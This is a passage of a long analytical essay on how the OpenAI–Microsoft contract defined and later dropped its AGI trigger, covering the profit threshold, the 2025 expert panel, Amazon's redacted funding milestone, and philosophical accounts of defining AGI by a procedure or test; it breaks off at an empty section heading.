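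Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost once AGI was declared. Willison says its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void, while GeekWire mentions only future models. OpenAI's phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits GeekWire's narrower reading better, because it implies that Microsoft would keep whatever it had licensed before the declaration. Even on that reading, Microsoft had a lot to lose, because it would have trouble competing with a company that sold AGI if it could sell only older models.

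In 2019, Microsoft's executives had reasons not to worry much about letting OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had been achieved. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had told colleagues in 2018 that he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more by selling it cloud computing than from the capped return on its investment, and OpenAI would presumably still need computing after it built AGI.

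### The profit threshold

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the two companies revised their agreement that year without publishing it. In December 2024 the news site The Information described documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. *Wired* reported in June 2025 that the contract's term for this was "sufficient AGI", and that Microsoft had to approve any claim to have reached it.

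The $100 billion threshold makes sense as a way of ending a financial relationship, though it is an odd measure of intelligence. OpenAI capped its early investors' returns. If Microsoft's rights lasted until OpenAI could earn enough to pay those investors in full, OpenAI could not end those rights by announcing AGI early. Similarly, a mortgage lender has a claim on the house until the borrower repays the loan, however the borrower earned the money.

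Two hypothetical products show that a profit threshold does not test for AGI. Suppose first that OpenAI earns $100 billion in profit from a program that can only design medicines. If profit alone is enough, the program counts as AGI and Microsoft can lose its rights, even though the program cannot write a letter or plan a delivery route.

That result does not quite follow from The Information's wording, because "only when" makes the ability to earn the profit a necessary condition but possibly not a sufficient one. If a system also had to meet the charter's definition, the drug designer would not qualify and Microsoft would keep its rights. The common summary of the deal, that the companies defined AGI as $100 billion in profit, is therefore accurate only if the profit threshold was the only test.

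Suppose OpenAI builds a system that can do any job as well as an expert, and gives it away, earning nothing. The reported criterion concerns the *ability* to generate profit, so OpenAI could argue that the system would have made $100 billion at a normal price. But the evidence would be a forecast of sales that never took place, and Microsoft could dispute it with a lower forecast.

Competition causes a similar problem even if OpenAI charges for the system. Suppose that several laboratories release equally good systems, and prices fall until OpenAI makes a profit of 2 per cent on sales of $200 billion a year. It then earns $4 billion a year and needs 25 years to reach the threshold. With no competitors, it might need only one or two. The system can do the same things in both cases, but it becomes "sufficient AGI" much sooner in the second. The reported wording also sets no period for earning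 the money. An ordinary business that made a profit of $5 billion a year would qualify after twenty years, and arguably on its first day, because it could already earn the total eventually.

The threshold had a practical advantage for Microsoft because accountants can measure past profits, and OpenAI was far from $100 billion. Its revenue in 2023, before any costs, was about $2 billion, so a board that declared "sufficient AGI" that year would have had very little evidence to show Microsoft.

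It is unclear how the profit threshold related to the board's power to declare AGI. GeekWire describes the board's declaration as the rule until October 2025, while The Information describes the profit threshold as the point at which AGI would be achieved. *Wired* describes both as parts of the same contract. GeekWire and The Information could both be right if the contract had two thresholds with different consequences, or if a declaration had no effect until the profits were expected.

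### Who gained from a declaration

OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI, since it could then keep its most valuable technology to itself. Willison quotes a story that the financial columnist Matt Levine made up in 2023, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and parts ways with them. The investors are furious but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to those terms. Microsoft had the opposite interest, since each year without a declaration gave it another generation of models to sell.

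OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It depended on Microsoft for money and most of its computers, and Microsoft might not have supplied more of either after losing its licence. OpenAI had also promised that its nonprofit would govern AGI, so its other investors and its employees could have lost profits along with Microsoft. An executive trying to raise the next $10 billion would have been more cautious about declaring AGI than a director with no financial stake, who might have been willing to do so as soon as the definition seemed to fit.

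The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to be careful about what it published. *Wired* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI researchers had drafted a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which placed AI systems on a scale instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. OpenAI had not released it, and some of *Wired*'s sources thought the contract with Microsoft was one reason. OpenAI denied holding the ideas back to protect the partnership.

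Whatever the reason for the delay, the paper could have complicated the talks. If OpenAI had published the scale and put its best model on the second level, Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted the paper to dispute any declaration of AGI by the board a year later. The clause also needed a single date, so the companies would still have had to agree on which of the five levels counted as AGI. But a published scale could have made a later declaration more credible, since OpenAI would have chosen its standard before it had a particular system to promote.

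### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 each company could block something the other wanted. OpenAI needed to convert its business into a public benefit corporation, and a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on its doing so by the end of the year. Microsoft could block the conversion. According to GeekWire, its 2019 investment had come with approval rights over "Major Decisions", which amounted to a veto because Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of the outside investors' money. OpenAI could threaten to declare that it had achieved AGI.

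The companies also disagreed widely about how much OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued it at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September and completed the deal on 28 October.

OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would from then on have to verify any declaration of AGI by the company. The announcement did not name the panel's members or define AGI. It did set out what would happen to several of Microsoft's rights:

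- *Exclusivity.* Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and remained the only cloud company to offer developers access to its models, until AGI.
- *Models and products.* Microsoft could use these through 2032, including models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails".
- *Research.* Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential methods, and models meant only for internal use, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
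- *Revenue share.* OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

The new terms greatly reduced the effect of declaring AGI. Microsoft could previously have lost access to AGI itself, but now it would keep the models whatever the panel decided, and its research rights would end by 2030 anyway. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2026, Microsoft would have lost four years of those rights, compared with one year if verification had come at the end of 2029. A fixed end date reduces the consequences of a mistake, although it does not make AGI any easier to recognise.

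The panel protected Microsoft against a false declaration of AGI, because OpenAI could no longer trigger the clause alone. In the arrangement that the companies announced, however, only OpenAI made declarations, which the panel then had to verify. If OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it, the terms would have continued as before. That would not have bothered Microsoft, which benefited from delay, but the clause could never have served as a public record of whether AGI existed.

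OpenAI's announcement also uses three expressions for what seems to be one event. Exclusivity lasts until "AGI", the revenue share lasts until the panel "verifies AGI", and limits on the computing power that Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology apply "prior to AGI being declared". If OpenAI declared AGI in January and the panel verified it in July, then, read literally, the limits on Microsoft would end in January and OpenAI's payments would end in July. Exclusivity would end in January, in July or on some earlier day when the system first worked. If the panel instead rejected the declaration, the limits might already have ended. These differences in wording could have affected millions of dollars, though the contract may settle them, since the blog post is only a summary.

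Microsoft's new stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI also changed its incentives. OpenAI had revenue of more than $20 billion in 2025. Suppose it had to pay Microsoft a fifth of that, or $4 billion a year. If verification ended the payments and OpenAI kept the money, Microsoft's share of it as a stockholder would be worth about $1.1 billion. Microsoft would still lose about $2.9 billion a year, so it had good reason to resist a declaration, though somewhat less than a licensee with no shares. It might also have gained if news of AGI had raised the value of its stake.

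### From AGI to fixed dates

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced a large investment by Amazon, it also published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that their agreement had not changed. According to OpenAI (2026), the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. Neither this statement nor the October announcement gave the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it was the charter's wording, the profit threshold or a combination of the two.

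Two months later the companies changed the agreement after all, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. It will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI.

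The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause had been dropped, and noted that The Verge had drawn the same conclusion. The inference is almost certainly right about the revenue share, because AGI would clearly count as technology progress. It is weaker for the research rights, which AGI could also have ended, because the announcement doesn't mention them.

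Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, largely removed the remaining doubt in September, at the briefing on GPT-6 Astra. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes an Axios report in which Brockman, asked about AGI, said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and described AGI as an idea tied to the company's mission, or a spiritual one. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes another reporter, according to whom Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI and referred in his answer to the old agreement with Microsoft.

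Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why they dropped the clause. The companies said they wanted simplicity, flexibility and certainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report from The Information that OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft was concerned this could violate their contract. Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) says the new terms also helped OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public.

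The dispute over Amazon explains why Microsoft's exclusivity ended, but not by itself why the AGI clause was dropped too. One likely reason is that the clause no longer mattered much. AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, but Microsoft was giving that up anyway. The main thing still at stake was the revenue share, and the contract could use a date for that instead of AGI.

A simple model shows when both sides would prefer a date. Suppose that OpenAI makes one payment a year, that there is a probability $h$ each year that the panel verifies AGI, and that the payments stop after the year in which it does. The expected number of payments is then

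$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,h\,(1-h)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{h}.$$

If the chance of AGI is 20 per cent each year, OpenAI can expect to make five payments, as many as under a fixed term from 2026 to 2030. If Microsoft thinks the chance is 30 per cent, it expects to receive only about 3.3 payments, and if OpenAI thinks it is 10 per cent, it expects to make ten, so both prefer the fixed term. But if these estimates are reversed and OpenAI is the more optimistic about AGI, as seems natural for the company building it, the fixed term looks worse to both, and one of them has to offer something else to reach a deal. The real agreement also included a cap on payments and the freedom to sell through other clouds, so we can't infer from it what either company believed about AGI.

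Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed the "AGI era" only 129 days after the payments to Microsoft stopped depending on AGI. The timing does suggest that he could speak more freely once nobody would treat his words as the first move in a legal dispute. But OpenAI was the party that would have gained from a declaration. If the October terms had still applied in September, it could have declared that Astra was AGI and, if the panel agreed, stopped paying Microsoft more than four years early. OpenAI gave up that option in April, either because it doubted that a panel would agree with Brockman or because it valued a cap on payments, a fixed end date and access to other clouds more highly.

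The case would not have been easy to win. A panel using the charter's definition would have wanted evidence about paid work, and Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's launch materials for Astra did not include a score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations.

### Amazon's redacted condition

OpenAI may have signed another contract with an AGI trigger while the one with Microsoft was still in force. In the February deal, according to OpenAI (2026), Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Two days earlier, during negotiations, The Information had reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments*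 (2026) cites the *Financial Times* for the same milestone.

Amazon had to file the agreement with the US securities regulator. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) says Amazon had to buy the remaining shares once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever happened first. The full text, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls meeting the milestones a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the definition is blacked out.

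Most of the trigger is public, except for the criterion. After a Mandatory Funding Event, OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon, which then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. A dispute would have gone to the Delaware Court of Chancery, without a jury. The commitment was to end no later than 31 December 2028. The companies blacked out the criterion, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was vague or as exact as a revenue figure.

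Altman seemed to deny the reports. GeekWire quotes him telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and takes this as a sign that Amazon's agreement had no AGI clause. Read literally, his statement could be true even if the agreement had one. Microsoft's rights would have stopped at AGI, whereas the reported milestone would have made Amazon start paying.

Amazon has since paid, investing $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to a filing of 31 July reported in PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The payments don't show that OpenAI had reached AGI or any other milestone, because the agreement also let Amazon buy "all or any portion" of the shares whenever it liked, even if no condition had been met.

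Amazon's partial payment in the second quarter looks voluntary, because a Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged it to buy all the remaining shares at once, though the agreement did allow a purchase in stages if the law permitted only part of it at first. The second payment could have been either voluntary or compulsory. The Information noted that OpenAI had not gone public and that Amazon gave no reason for paying. Amazon may simply have wanted the shares, since the agreement fixed their price in February and they would have been a bargain if OpenAI's value had risen since.

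If the Amazon agreement included an AGI milestone, OpenAI stood to gain from AGI under two contracts between February and April. It would have received $35 billion from Amazon and could have stopped sharing its revenue with Microsoft. Both reasons to declare AGI had gone by September, when Brockman made his remark, so the remark would have been true of the Amazon agreement too, whatever the redactions cover.

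### Why companies sign vague terms

Lawyers for Microsoft and OpenAI must have noticed that "most economically valuable work" is hard to measure. Scholars of contract law have argued that parties often leave terms vague on purpose and for good reason.

According to Robert Scott and George Triantis in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), the parties to a contract can spend money at the start on negotiating and drafting a precise term, or they can write a vague one such as "reasonable efforts" and pay more later, but only if they end up in court. The court also knows what actually happened, which the drafters could only guess.

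In symbols, let $D$ be the extra cost of drafting a precise term, $q$ the probability of a dispute, and $L$ the extra cost of resolving that dispute under a vague term, including the risk that the court gets it wrong. Vagueness is cheaper when

$$q L < D.$$

If a precise test for AGI would have cost, say, $5 million to negotiate, and a court fight over a vague one would cost $200 million, the vague term is the better choice as long as the chance of a fight is below 2.5 per cent. In 2019, when a senior Microsoft researcher had seen no sign of AGI at OpenAI, the chance may have seemed about that low. By 2025 a dispute was much more likely and the sums at stake were far larger, so it made sense to spend more on the clause. The move from a bare definition to a profit figure, then a panel and finally a date is roughly what this theory predicts.

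The theory explains the first version less well, because it usually assumes that vagueness leaves the decision to a neutral court, and in 2019 the companies left it to OpenAI's board. A vague criterion then works more like an option that one party can exercise, even if the other can sue afterwards. Hindsight would also have helped a judge less than usual, because even years later a judge might know exactly which jobs a system could do and still not know whether to count them by wages or by hours.

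In 2019 the companies could instead have agreed to end the licence on a fixed date, which would have been simple and precise. They probably didn't because a date would not have served the purpose of the clause. OpenAI had told the public that AGI should benefit everyone, and the term "AGI", though vague, referred to what OpenAI wanted to keep out of the deal. If the licence had run until 2030, AGI built in 2028 would have gone to Microsoft. A licence that ended in 2022 would have given Microsoft little reason to invest.

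Albert Choi and George Triantis give a different defence of vagueness in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010). They study the *material adverse change* clause, which lets the buyer of a company withdraw if the company suffers a serious enough setback between signing and completion. The parties could define this as, say, a 20 per cent fall in earnings. They usually leave it vague, although they negotiate hard over the exceptions and the deals are large enough that they could afford more precise drafting.

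Choi and Triantis argue that the cost of litigation can be useful. With a precise earnings threshold, a buyer who regrets the deal can leave as soon as earnings fall below it, even if the business is sound. With a vague one, the buyer faces an expensive and uncertain lawsuit, so it will tend to withdraw only when the damage is serious enough that it is likely to win. Earnings are also an imperfect proxy that a seller can manipulate, for instance by postponing repairs, whereas a court applying a vague standard can consider all the evidence.

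Part of this applies to AGI. The examples of the drug designer and the free system show that the profit threshold had the faults of a precise proxy. A vague definition might have discouraged OpenAI from declaring AGI based on one good benchmark result, because OpenAI would have expected Microsoft to sue. If OpenAI had built a system that clearly did most of the world's work, Microsoft would have had little chance of winning a lawsuit and might have conceded.

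But the argument depends on a court whose rulings the parties can roughly predict. Delaware judges have decided a series of disputes over material adverse changes, and in 2018 they let a buyer withdraw on this ground for the first time, in a case about the drug maker Akorn. No court has ruled on whether a system is AGI. A merger clause also usually has to last only a few months, and the parties can imagine most of what might go wrong in that time. The AGI clause lasted almost seven years, during which OpenAI went from a research laboratory with no commercial product to a company with revenue of $20 billion.

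The threat of a lawsuit also restrains a party only if it has to make the declaration. OpenAI could benefit from the clause without declaring AGI, because the possibility that it might gave Microsoft a reason to negotiate. In 2025 Microsoft agreed to the restructuring that OpenAI needed, and in return obtained a panel and rights to models built after AGI. GeekWire reports that the deal "defused" the clause. It is impossible to say how much Microsoft conceded for that, since the same agreement also settled the size of its stake and a $250 billion order for cloud computing.

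## What it means for a definition to be procedural

OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, but they did not publish a definition for the panel to use. A *procedural definition* of AGI would deliberately specify only a test or a body, and a system would count as AGI once it passed the test or the body ruled in its favour. Whether this makes sense depends on whether the panel would be discovering a fact about the system, as a doctor discovers an infection, or creating one, as a registrar creates a marriage.

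### A cake, a trial and a bet

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes procedures by whether people can tell what the right outcome would be without carrying out the procedure. Suppose several people want to divide a cake equally. One of them cuts it, and the others choose their pieces first. The cutter gets the largest possible share by cutting equal pieces, so the procedure reliably produces a result that everyone could have described beforehand. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice and thinks it is rare in matters of practical importance.

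A criminal trial also has an independent standard, because the court should convict defendants only if they committed the crime. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that result. Even an honest, careful court will sometimes convict an innocent person, so Rawls calls the trial an imperfect procedure.

When gamblers make a series of fair bets, no standard set in advance determines how much money each of them should end up with. Whatever they end up with is fair, provided they all joined in freely and nobody cheated. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice.

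A procedure for identifying AGI is *evidential* if it aims at a result that is right independently of the procedure, as the cake-cutting and the trial do. It is *constitutive* if it makes its own result right, as the betting does. Rawls points out that people must actually carry out a pure procedure, such as the betting, for its result to be right. Fair bets could have produced almost any distribution of money, so showing that they could have produced a particular one does not justify it. Whether someone committed a burglary, however, does not depend on whether a trial is held.

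The distinction affects when a system becomes AGI. Under an evidential procedure, a system could be AGI for months before anyone tested it. Under a constitutive one, no system is AGI until it has passed the procedure, so a laboratory that kept its best model secret would never have AGI, whatever the model could do. Anyone disputing the result of a constitutive procedure could still object that someone had broken the rules, for instance by obtaining the test questions in advance, but not that a properly conducted test had given the wrong answer.

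Morss disagrees with Rawls about trials, arguing that pure procedural justice is the better model of what people want from a criminal court, because good procedure makes good criminal law. But most people think new DNA evidence can show that a properly run court convicted the wrong person, which would be impossible if guilt were nothing more than the result of a proper trial. To help classify a procedure for AGI, we can likewise ask whether later evidence could show that a properly reached verdict was mistaken.

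### Final rulings and mistaken ones

"AGI is what the panel says it is" sounds constitutive. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart considered a similar sentence, "the law is what the courts say it is", and compared judges with the scorer in a game. Players without a scorer apply the scoring rule themselves and usually agree. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, they can settle disputes quickly, and their own opinions of the score no longer affect the result. But the scoring rule does not change, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts.

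Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Players who talk about the score in this game can only be predicting what the scorer will announce, and it makes no sense to ask whether the scorer got it right.

A contract could have a panel decide whether a system is AGI, and could either require the panel to apply a criterion or let it decide as it likes. If the panel has to apply a criterion, an engineer who thinks a system is AGI is applying the same criterion unofficially, and a panel member who votes no can argue that the others have misjudged the evidence. If the panel can decide as it likes, the engineer can only predict the vote, and the dissenting member can only report a different preference. A contract could also define AGI as a particular test score, which would remove the need for judgement.

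| What the contract provides | Kind of procedure | Can a properly reached result be mistaken? | When a system becomes AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criterion, and a panel to apply it | Evidential | Yes, even if it is final | When it first meets the criterion |
| A panel that may decide as it likes | Constitutive | No | When the panel rules |
| A test score and no other criterion | Constitutive | No | When it passes the test |

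OpenAI's announcement used the word "verified", which suggests an evidential procedure, since people normally verify something that is already true. But outsiders don't know how much discretion the unpublished criterion would have left to the members.

Even a panel with a criterion would have to make some choices where the criterion leaves a gap. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that Hart allowed judges a limited power to create law where existing law leaves a gap, and denied only that this turns a court into a game of scorer's discretion. A panel using OpenAI's charter would be plainly wrong to certify a chess program, but the charter doesn't specify whether to measure work by wages or by hours. If the two measures gave different answers for a system, the panel's choice would determine whether it was AGI under the contract. The procedure would then be evidential in clear cases and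 constitutive in borderline ones, which are the cases where the parties would be most likely to need the panel.

A ruling can both report a fact and create one. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) describes a paradox that the legal theorist Dick Ruiter found in this idea. If a judge's verdict makes someone guilty, then a judge who convicts an innocent person has apparently said something true. The paper's solution is that the verdict belongs to two discussions. It ends the dispute between the prosecution and the defence and makes the defendant legally guilty. It is also a claim that the judge has to defend with reasons to anyone who might appeal. That claim can be false, but the conviction stands until someone overturns it. Similarly, a panel's ruling could end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft on the day it was issued, even if critics showed that the panel had misunderstood what the system could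 do.

### Defining a concept by a measurement

Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, proposed that physicists define all their concepts by procedures. He was reacting to Einstein, who had asked how an observer would find out whether two distant events happen at the same time, and had shown that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Physicists had assumed that the answer was the same for everyone. Bridgman concluded that they would avoid such shocks if they defined concepts by what they do to measure them. In his view, anyone who can determine the length of every object knows what length is, and the concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". He also had a practical reason to think about measurement, because the pressures in his laboratory were so high that all existing gauges broke down and he had to devise new ways of measuring them (Stanford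 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009).

Bridgman accepted that two sets of operations define two concepts. A builder measures a wall by laying a rod along it, while a surveyor measures a large piece of land partly by sighting along beams of light. Bridgman thought that, strictly, these two kinds of length should have different names. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* notes that on this view there are as many "lengths" as there are ways of measuring length. Bridgman justified using one name on the practical ground that the methods give the same number, within experimental error, wherever both apply.

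Tests of AGI do not agree in this way. GPT-6 Astra beat the typical human player's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, but it could still fall well short of AGI on a psychologist's set of tests. Even on ARC-AGI-3 alone, its score depended on the software adapter, and Bridgman would have counted the results with and without it as measurements of two different things. He worried about such details, asking whether a physicist measuring a moving street car should jump on from behind with the measuring stick or let the car pick them up from in front. Only experiments could show that the choice made no difference. Anyone who defines AGI by a test therefore has to specify in detail how the test is run.

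Philosophers raised several objections to Bridgman's proposal. Donald Gillies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, pointed out that if a measurement defines a concept, the measurement is automatically valid, so nobody can ask whether it is a good one. Carl Hempel complained that concepts would multiply without end, whereas scientists want a simple and unified account of nature. Agreement between different tests would also lose its significance, because there would be no underlying concept that they both measure. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both happen to read 37.

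In 1938 Bridgman admitted that his statement about concepts and operations went too far when taken out of context. Some psychologists used the method more modestly. Edward Tolman, for example, measured hunger in rats by the time since their last meal, but did not deny that hunger is a feeling.

Hempel's objection does not matter much to two companies that need one verdict from one test, but Gillies's matters more. If a licence defines AGI as a score of 90 on a certain test, neither company can argue under the licence that the test is a poor measure of AGI. They can only judge how well the test measures AGI while they are choosing it, and for that they need some idea of AGI that does not come from the test.

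### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with an imitation game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. Aguilera Briones says Turing replaced the question because the concept of thinking resisted definition. People who disagree about what thinking is can still agree on whether the interrogator guessed correctly.

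Turing treated winning the game as strong evidence of thinking, but he did not claim that thinking consists in winning. He acknowledged that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would play badly, so losing would show little. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine could be built that played well. Failure has to count for more in a contract, because the licensee either keeps its rights or loses them.

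The game was also incomplete as a procedure. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast rather than a pass mark, and it does not specify how many interrogators to use or how experienced they should be. Nobody had to accept the result either, so people who doubted that machines could think could keep doubting it when programs became good at the game. Two companies that sign a contract, by contrast, can agree to accept the outcome.

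### The case for a procedural trigger

The argument for using a procedure in a contract or law has four steps.

1. People who disagree about what AGI is can still agree on a way to settle whether a particular system counts.
2. A trigger needs a verdict on a particular system, not a theory of intelligence.
3. A procedure can produce that verdict even if nobody has a theory.
4. So, in a trigger, a procedure can do the work of a definition.

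People often do what the first step describes, as when rival teams accept a referee or heirs who cannot agree on who should have a painting draw lots for it. The second step is true because other decisions have to wait for the verdict. *Final But Not Infallible* quotes the philosopher John Searle, who observed that some institutions need an authority to settle a disputed fact before they can go ahead. For some rules, such as Hart's example of which side of the road to drive on, having a clear answer matters more than what the answer is.

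The third step is most useful for cases that the drafters of a contract did not foresee, where ordinary definitions are weakest. No drafter can foresee every kind of AI system, but a panel can still rule on an unexpected one, such as ten thousand cooperating agents. Rawls saw a similar advantage in pure procedural justice. If the rules are fair and people follow them, nobody has to keep track of the endless variety of individual circumstances.

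The conclusion is true but fairly weak, because tossing a coin also satisfies all four steps. Two companies could toss one every January and end the licence if it came up heads. This would always give a verdict, but no company would sign such a contract, because the parties want the verdict to depend on what the system can do. A good procedure therefore has to keep some connection to the concept it replaces, and the main objections are about how easily it can lose that connection.

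### Having nothing to apply

Suppose a contract requires five experts to decide whether a system is AGI, without further guidance. One thinks AGI means doing most jobs, another thinks it means learning quickly, and a third thinks it requires a robot body. If they vote three to two, the result may depend more on the definitions they already held than on the system.

Courts, however, manage with very general criteria. The law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care, without listing every precaution. Hart explains that judges balance the risk of harm against the burden of preventing it, and that their decisions gradually make the standard more definite. Courts have decided a great many negligence cases, whereas a panel whose ruling ends a contract can say yes only once, with at most a few earlier refusals to guide it.

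A better solution is to give the panel a criterion, even a vague one, and let the panel settle only what the criterion leaves open. This makes the procedure workable, but part of the objection stands, because the procedure then completes a definition instead of replacing it.

### Absurd results that still bind

A constitutive procedure can also give a result that nobody would defend. Suppose a licence defines AGI as a score of at least 90 on a particular test, and a small program that has memorised the answers scores 95. It can do nothing else, but it is AGI under the licence, so the licensee loses its rights.

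Every final authority carries some risk of this kind. The parties could allow appeals, but as Hart points out, the appeals have to end with someone who can also make mistakes. They could instead make an exception for obviously absurd results, but someone would then have to recognise those results by a standard other than the test, and the test would become evidence of AGI rather than its definition. That may be better, though it gives up some of the certainty that made the test attractive.

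Hart also observes that a game can survive some bad rulings. Cricket turns into "scorer's discretion" only if bad rulings become frequent or the scorer rejects the scoring rule. This is less reassuring for AGI, because a single mistaken ruling could end a licence, while one mistake seldom decides a cricket match with hundreds of runs. The parties can protect themselves better by making less depend on the ruling, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2025 when they gave several of Microsoft's rights fixed end dates.

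### Who designs the procedure

Hart quotes Bishop Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the real lawgiver. Whoever chooses the test or instructs the panel may have similar power over a definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones accepts that even a procedure for comparing definitions of AGI cannot be neutral, because its criteria express a view about what matters. Its designers can still apply the criteria consistently, disclose the values behind them and let others challenge them. The paper compares a definition written by a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which people have reason to distrust whatever its technical merits.

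The person who cuts the cake gets whatever piece the others leave, so they have a reason to cut it evenly. A licence has no equivalent protection, because a licensor that designs a test to be easy cannot afterwards swap places with the licensee.

Negotiation gives the parties some protection, and a simple calculation shows how much. Let $V$ be the value of the rights that pass from the licensee to the licensor when AGI arrives. Let $p$ be the probability that the panel will find that a system is AGI, $q$ the probability that a court would find this under a vague clause, and $s$ the amount each side saves by avoiding court. If both sides make the same estimates, the licensor prefers the panel when $(p-q)V + s > 0$, and the licensee prefers it when $(q-p)V + s > 0$. Both prefer it only if

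$$|p-q| < \frac{s}{V}.$$

If the rights are worth $4 billion and each side would save $100 million in legal costs, one company will refuse the panel if its chance of finding AGI differs from the court's by more than 2.5 percentage points, unless that company gets something else in return. So the parties to a contract have good reason to examine the panel's design closely, and people who disagree about AGI may find it almost as hard to agree on a procedure once they can predict its result. Employees and members of the public whom the verdict would affect have no such bargaining power.

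### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, expresses this dependence on design mathematically. The sentence "system $A$ is AGI" is incomplete, the paper argues, until one specifies four other things:

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B).$$

- $\mathcal{T}$ is the family of tasks that the system might face.
- $\mu$ is the distribution of those tasks, which gives the probability of each kind.
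- $\Pi$ is the measure of how well the system performs a task.
- $B$ is the budget, which limits computing power, memory, practice, time and the use of outside tools.

A system then has to meet nine conditions. The condition for breadth is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

One condition requires the system to score at least $\theta$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, on a task $\tau$ drawn at random from $\mu$. If $\theta$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 5 per cent, it must score 0.8 or more on at least 95 per cent of tasks. The other conditions require it to learn a new task quickly, benefit from experience on earlier tasks, combine skills, cope with small changes, pursue general goals, use tools well, judge its own chances of success accurately and respect constraints.

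Majumdar first proves that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes one task that the system does well and another that it does badly. The system passes if the distribution contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second. Nobody would use such extreme distributions, but ordinary ones can also give different results. Under OpenAI's charter, for example, the result can depend on whether work is weighted by wages or by hours.

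The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can reverse the verdict. This is true only of systems that are already close to the limit. Suppose the system fails a share $f$ of tasks, and someone replaces a share $\eta$ of the distribution with a task that it always fails. Its failure rate rises to $f + \eta(1-f)$, so it loses its breadth when

$$\eta > \frac{\delta - f}{1-f}.$$

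If the contract tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks and the system fails on 4 per cent, the designer can reverse the verdict by replacing just over 1 per cent of the tasks with ones the system fails. If the system almost never fails, the designer has to replace about 5 per cent. A designer can therefore easily reverse the verdict on a borderline system, but has to change the test more noticeably to fail a strong one.

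Majumdar goes too far in concluding that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they specify the distribution of tasks. A person who copes with every kind of conversation that comes up in French is clearly fluent, even though nobody has specified a distribution of conversations for the phrase "fluent in French". Majumdar does allow claims about a limited set of distributions, so a contract could require a system to pass both when tasks are weighted by wages and when they are weighted by hours. It could not sensibly require a pass under every possible distribution, because one of them consists entirely of the system's worst task.

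### Why no program can certify AGI perfectly

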